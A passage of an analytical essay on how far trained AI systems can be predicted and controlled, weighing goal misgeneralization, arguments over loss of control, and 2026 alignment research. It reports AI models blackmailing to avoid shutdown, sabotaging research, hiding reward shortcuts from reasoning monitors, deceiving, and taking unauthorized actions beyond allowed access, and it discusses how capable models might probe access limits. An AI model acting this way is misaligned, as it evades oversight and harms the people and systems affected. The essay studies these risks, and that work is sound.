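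These were deliberate experiments, but unintended traits also reach customers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered its users. It praised their poor ideas, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI suspected that together the changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the standard tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery.

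Researchers had known for years that training on human approval can encourage flattery, so OpenAI could have predicted this kind of problem. It probably could not have predicted that this combination of changes would make the problem so much worse. The episode is evidence of both poor testing and limits to what anyone could foresee.

There are some hints that models' conduct follows its own trends. Anthropic scored four recent models for misaligned behavior in automated tests, where lower is better. According to 机器之心, the scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, in order of the strength of their pretraining. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognizing that it was in a test, so some of the improvement may be specific to tests. Four models from one company are also weak evidence for a forecast.

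Kaplan also warns that a model's behavior can depend on small mistakes in training. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a flaw in the rewards for even one of them can encourage bad behavior. Nobody can predict a future mistake of this kind from a smooth trend across earlier models.

Rare behavior is hard to predict even when testers use realistic conversations. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. If the product then handles 100 million conversations a day, the behavior will occur about 100 times a day. The insurer in the earlier example doesn't have this problem, because deaths are common enough to count and one unusual death won't ruin the company.

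### Designed software also surprises its makers

Programmers often fail to predict what their own software will do, so one might object that unpredictability has little to do with being grown. Binary search, for example, finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. It takes only a few lines of code, and generations of students had learned it as a model of correct programming. Yet in 2006 Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in the standard library of the Java programming language, admitted that it had contained an error for about nine years. The program found the middle by adding two positions and dividing by two. In lists of more than about a billion items, the sum could exceed the largest number the program could store, and the search failed.

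Knowing every rule a system follows may not be enough to predict what it will do. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that follows a table of rules. One such machine has only ten rules, and it runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Researchers found it around 1990. They could see all the rules of every machine that size, but nobody proved until 2024 that none of them runs longer before stopping.

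Rice's theorem, which Majumdar used to argue that no program can certify AGI, sets a general limit on predicting what programs will do. For example, no method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it ever prints the number 7. The limit applies equally to programs written by people and those produced by training.

The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that only grown systems are unpredictable. It also doesn't show that designed and grown systems are equally unpredictable, because programmers only have to predict the programs they write, and they can write programs that are easier to predict.

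For a language model producing a single token, the main obstacle to prediction is the number of possible inputs, not the theorem. The model does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so in principle someone could try every input and record the results. But Llama's vocabulary allows about 10^51 different prompts of just ten tokens, far too many to check. The theorem's limit becomes relevant when a harness lets the model run indefinitely with unlimited memory.

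A programmer can still respond to a surprise quite differently. Bloch's program had an intended procedure, which anyone could compare with what it did. Once he knew about the error, he could point to the line that caused it, state which lists it affected and explain why all shorter lists were safe, including those nobody had ever tried. This advantage is weaker for very large programs, especially old ones whose programmers have left, because no one may understand how all the parts interact. But people can often still divide such a program into parts and prove something about one of them.

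When GPT-4o flattered users, OpenAI had no intended procedure to check the model's behavior against. It could identify the training changes that probably caused the problem and measure how often the model flattered people in a sample of conversations, but it could not list the conversations in which the model would flatter someone or prove that it would behave well in all the others.

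## How far a trained system can be controlled

Developers can usually stop a model that runs on their own computers, but they have much less control over what training inclines it to do. For example, OpenAI could withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, even though it couldn't prove how any version would behave. People disagree about how dangerous this limited control would be in a more powerful system.

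### Shaping, correcting and restricting

Controlling an AI system can mean shaping what it tends to do, correcting a particular output, or restricting and stopping it. Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes promises refunds that the shop doesn't allow. The developer could train the model further so that it rarely makes such promises. The shop could add a rule to the software around the model that blocks any message offering more than $50. It could also deny the chatbot access to the payment system, and switch it off if the promises continue.

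Being able to switch a system off doesn't guarantee being able to shape its behavior, or the reverse. A shop that can switch off its chatbot may still be unable to make it polite. Meta shaped the behavior of Llama 3.1 through training, but it can't switch off the copies that other people have downloaded.

Correcting one of a model's outputs can change others, because the model uses the same weights for many outputs. The one-weight model that triples its input gives 6 for an input of 2. Making it give 8 means changing the weight from 3 to 4, which also changes its answer for an input of 5 from 15 to 20. A large model has enough weights that its developers can change one answer with less effect on the rest, but they still have to test for side effects. A handwritten rule in the harness can replace one answer exactly, though it may not apply to a slightly different question.

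### From training to loss of control

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument begins with the difficulty of shaping a system and ends with people losing the ability to restrict it. It runs roughly like this:

1. Training rewards behavior. It changes the weights according to what a model does, whatever the reason it does it.
2. Many different inner tendencies can produce the same behavior in training.
3. Those tendencies lead to different behavior in new situations.
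4. More capable systems meet more new situations, including ones they create themselves.
5. So a superhuman system would probably pursue aims that its developers never intended, and it could prevent them from correcting it.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a hypothetical AI system trained to paint a barn red. The system might have come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors, and most likely a mixture of many things. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different results if the system became much smarter and could choose what to do next.

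Their main evidence for the third and fourth steps is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, but few rushed to donate when sperm and egg banks let them have hundreds of children. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children around the world to be born with one of their chromosomes. People have 46 chromosomes, so this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children, but about 49% of more than 1,500 respondents declined. Yudkowsky and Soares don't take the poll very seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing". The human taste for sweetness also bears on the fourth step, because it became a problem only once people had the technology to make things like Oreos, as Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking.

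The first two steps follow fairly directly from how training works. The third is an empirical claim that researchers have tested in a video game.

### The agent that ran right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network to play CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level.

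They call this goal misgeneralization, and they define it using the path τ that an agent takes through an unfamiliar environment. It occurs if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

p_agt(τ) is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal takes that path, averaged over many possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is the probability that a system not pursuing a goal takes it. An agent that moves at random fails the second condition and is merely incompetent. The CoinRun agent meets both conditions because it kept its skill and used it to go to the wrong place.

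A much simpler agent shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives every place in a level a score and goes to the place with the highest one:

score = c × (1 if the coin is there, otherwise 0) + r × (1 if it is the right-hand end, otherwise 0)

Training adjusts the weights c and r until the score of each place matches the reward for reaching it. If the coin is always at the end, the end should score 10, so any weights that add up to 10 match the reward exactly.

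| c | r | Score of the end in training | Coin's score when it is elsewhere | Score of the end without the coin | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | The coin |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | The coin |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 | The end |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | The end |

All four agents have a loss of zero in training, so gradient descent doesn't change any of them. Adding levels where the coin is somewhere other than the end removes the ambiguity. Reaching the end without the coin earns no reward in these levels, so r has to be 0, and only the first agent fits.

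In the real experiment, too, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much better when they placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The problem was easy to fix once researchers knew which two things training had failed to separate.

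This failure could have been harder to notice, because the coin is often in the agent's way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a trained agent collected the coin in 59% of levels. That looks like partial success on its own, but a crude program that only moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.5%.

Neural networks tend to find simple solutions, so counting all the tendencies that would fit the training exaggerates the danger. This is reassuring only if the intended tendency is also the simple one, and in CoinRun it wasn't, since running right is easier to learn than finding a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect unintended goals to be easier to learn in many cases, either because they are simpler or because they bring more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. After training where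 keys were scarce, it still collected every key when they were plentiful before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys gained it nothing.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that the CoinRun agent has no internal representation of the coin at all, which weakens the comparison with language models. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about honesty and harm, and can usually tell them apart in a description. Its developers need it to act on concepts it already has, which may be easier than teaching it concepts it lacks.

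Trinh and Nguyen also tried letting the agent ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved its results, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after making a mistake. An agent that doesn't represent the coin presumably can't detect that it is running past one.

### Access to every weight

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their main reason is that developers can observe and modify everything inside a model. Breeders can't adjust an animal's brain, and parents and teachers can only give a child examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children still grow up reasonably kind. AI developers can calculate how to change each weight to make a desired behavior more likely. They can also reset a model, which erases its memory of earlier attempts, and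 repeat an experiment as often as they like.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepts that this kind of access is a real difference between language models and brains. Nobody can measure every neuron in a mouse, let alone run gradient descent on them. But he adds that if a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana", finding a satisfying explanation could take decades, whereas if an airplane tilts to the left, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly. He thinks neither fact alone is enough reason for optimism or pessimism. Researchers can now explain some, but not all, outputs much faster than that.

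Developers who can change every weight may still not know which change to make. Gradient descent calculates a change, but only to reduce a chosen loss on the training data. Langosco and colleagues had full access to the CoinRun agent's weights, but this didn't prevent the problem, and the solution was to change the levels.

Belrose and Pope go further and argue that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because it could use the same circuitry to improve performance. That may well happen to a plan that takes up a significant part of the network. But gradient descent has nothing to correct in a tendency that doesn't increase the training loss, as with the agent whose weights are 1 and 9. How much useless or harmful machinery survives in practice depends on the network and the training, so it can't be determined from the general argument alone.

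Byrnes objects more broadly that the essay depends on future AI systems resembling today's language models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them. If a system kept learning, its weights would change as it read new material, and earlier experiments on it might no longer apply. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. A developer who fixed that by letting a model update its own weights would bring it closer to AGI but lose some of the control that Belrose and Pope describe.

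*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply, grants that researchers can probably work out what is going on inside AI systems eventually, but warns that dangerous systems may come first. Byrnes also points out that an easy technical solution would not protect people from developers who decided not to use it.

### Breeding, medicines and trial and error

People have long controlled things they didn't understand. Breeders produced gentle dogs long before anyone knew about genes, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it works. By analogy, if developers kept training for friendliness and checked the result at every stage, they could expect friendly models. They can also choose billions of training examples, which gives them far more influence than a breeder has.

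Breeding has side effects. People who selected pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. But the breeders started with a familiar animal, so they had a good idea of what else might change. Nobody has comparable experience with new kinds of AI models, and a developer can only check for the side effects that someone thinks of.

The more important reply is that breeding and medicine rely on safe trial and error. A breeder can stop breeding from a vicious dog. Drug companies test a new medicine on a small group of volunteers before they try it on thousands of people, and they can end the trial if the drug proves harmful. A sufficiently capable AI system might be able to prevent its developers from shutting it down, in which case they would not get a second attempt. A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test, which a drug cannot do.

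So far, AI developers have had many chances to learn from mistakes. Researchers found, without anyone being harmed, that training a model on insecure code can make it malicious in general, and they now look for this problem. If dangerous tendencies appear first in systems too weak to resist correction, people can learn to deal with them as breeders and doctors did. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these lessons would apply to stronger systems, because a system that is smarter, or has more control over what it encounters, faces a situation the weaker ones never faced.

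No such system has existed, so neither side can cite a record of how one behaves. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by increasing ability in small steps and giving models realistic opportunities to misbehave at each step. The argument from training gives a convincing reason not to treat good behavior as proof of good aims. Its last step also assumes that the mismatch between intended and actual aims will be large and that developers won't discover it in time. The evidence on shaping current models is relevant to both assumptions.

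### Shaping models in 2026

Anthropic uses a constitution to train its Claude models. *Scaling Laws*, an interview with Amanda Askell of Anthropic (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), discusses how the company uses the document in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. But Anthropic warns in its announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it.

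Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested one way of making such a document more effective. After pretraining, they trained models first on invented documents discussing the intended values, then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples ended up with different values, depending on which documents had been used in the earlier step. This supports the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the same examples were compatible with more than one set of values. It also shows that developers can influence which set a model adopts.

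Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that nearly all of the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test Claude acted on its own with tools such as email. In that unfamiliar setting, it apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of whom come from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

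The obvious remedy, training the model on examples of the assistant resisting similar temptations, worked surprisingly badly. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
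| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice in the last row came from conversations in which a person, not the AI, had to decide what to do. Text about similar temptations was much closer to the tests, but it took 28 times as much of it to work as well. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Training other models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the tests, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

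Direct training on the test situations also made the blackmail test a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test and looked as safe there as Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out situations in which even the better model would do something catastrophic.

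These results count against a simple version of the third step, in which good behavior never carries over to new situations. Some training did carry over to quite different situations, and the researchers learned something about which kinds do. But in December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that worked best, and their first attempt failed in the way Lindsey describes.

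Developers are getting faster at correcting faults they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents relied on an existing test for each problem, so they could not work this way on a tendency nobody had identified.

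Training against a measured fault can also hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to get credit without doing the task properly. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judging the model by its reasoning would have greatly overstated its improvement.

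This is the clearest case from 2026 of training producing something other than what developers wanted, and it follows directly from the first step of the argument. However, Google discovered the problem, and cites it as an example of why it doesn't deliberately penalize what models write in their reasoning. That reasoning may become less useful anyway. Lindsey notes that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

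Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones, as he writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. That view also seems reasonable given the evidence from 2026. Developers can shape models substantially, and their methods are improving. But they still have to test whether a method has worked, and these results don't guarantee that it will work on a much more capable system.

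### Tests and limits on access

A developer that fails to shape a model as intended can still refuse to release it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

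The episode suggests that shaping is unreliable, since a leading developer had trained a model that it didn't consider fit for release. Restriction worked better in this case, because the tests found the problem and the company acted on the results at some commercial cost. The episode can't show how many problems such tests miss.

After release, people can limit what a system is able to do. An AI agent that sorts a company's invoices may need to read them, but it doesn't need permission to make payments. Such limits work whatever the model's aims are, as long as the software around the model enforces them correctly. Suppose a model attempts something unauthorized in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the limits stop 99% of these attempts. Over a million tasks, it would make 1,000 attempts, and about ten would succeed. That calculation assumes the model doesn't look for weaknesses in the limits,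 but a capable model might try one method after another until it found one that worked.

The limits can also be missing by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. The models should not have been able to reach the internet, but an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was allowed to use the internet but took a series of unauthorized actions there.

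Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A correctly configured environment would have kept these models off the internet, and a better-behaved model might not have used the access it was accidentally given. Using both kinds of control is therefore much safer than relying on one. The incidents were also a form of trial and error, carried out on computer systems whose owners had not agreed to it.

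Restrictions also make a system less useful. An assistant that can't send email can't answer a customer, and one that needs approval for every step saves little time. Companies will be tempted to loosen the limits as models improve, and more will then depend on how well they have shaped the models' behavior.

### Programs that can be proved correct

For some jobs, people can have the model write a conventional program and then run that program instead of the model. A person first states exactly what property the program must have. The model then writes the program and a proof that it has this property, and a separate proof checker examines every step of the proof. If the checker is sound, people don't need to trust the model.

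Formal proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. For one library, written for RISC-V computer processors, it proved that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

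A proof about how a program behaves gives much stronger control than anyone has over a model, because it covers every input within the proof's limits. Software written by a model can therefore be more predictable than the model itself.

However, the proof covers only the property that someone stated. A program that never has a memory error may still calculate the wrong tax or send a password to the wrong person. A dishonest model could hide such a flaw in a program with a valid proof. People can add more properties, but somebody has to check that each one expresses what they want. If the model writes the properties too, that check becomes the weak point.

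A proof also depends on its assumptions. The RISC-V result doesn't apply to larger inputs or to programs that do several things at once. A proof that assumed the computer could store numbers of any size would have missed the error in Bloch's binary search, which appeared only when a sum became too large to store. Faulty hardware could also make a correctly proved program fail.

A proof about a program also doesn't establish anything about the model's other behavior. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries are no evidence about how it would act if someone gave it access to a company's email. Many jobs people give to language models can't be turned into provable programs. The shop with the chatbot could use a program that provably never pays out more than $50, but it would still need a person or a model to decide whether a particular customer deserves a refund.
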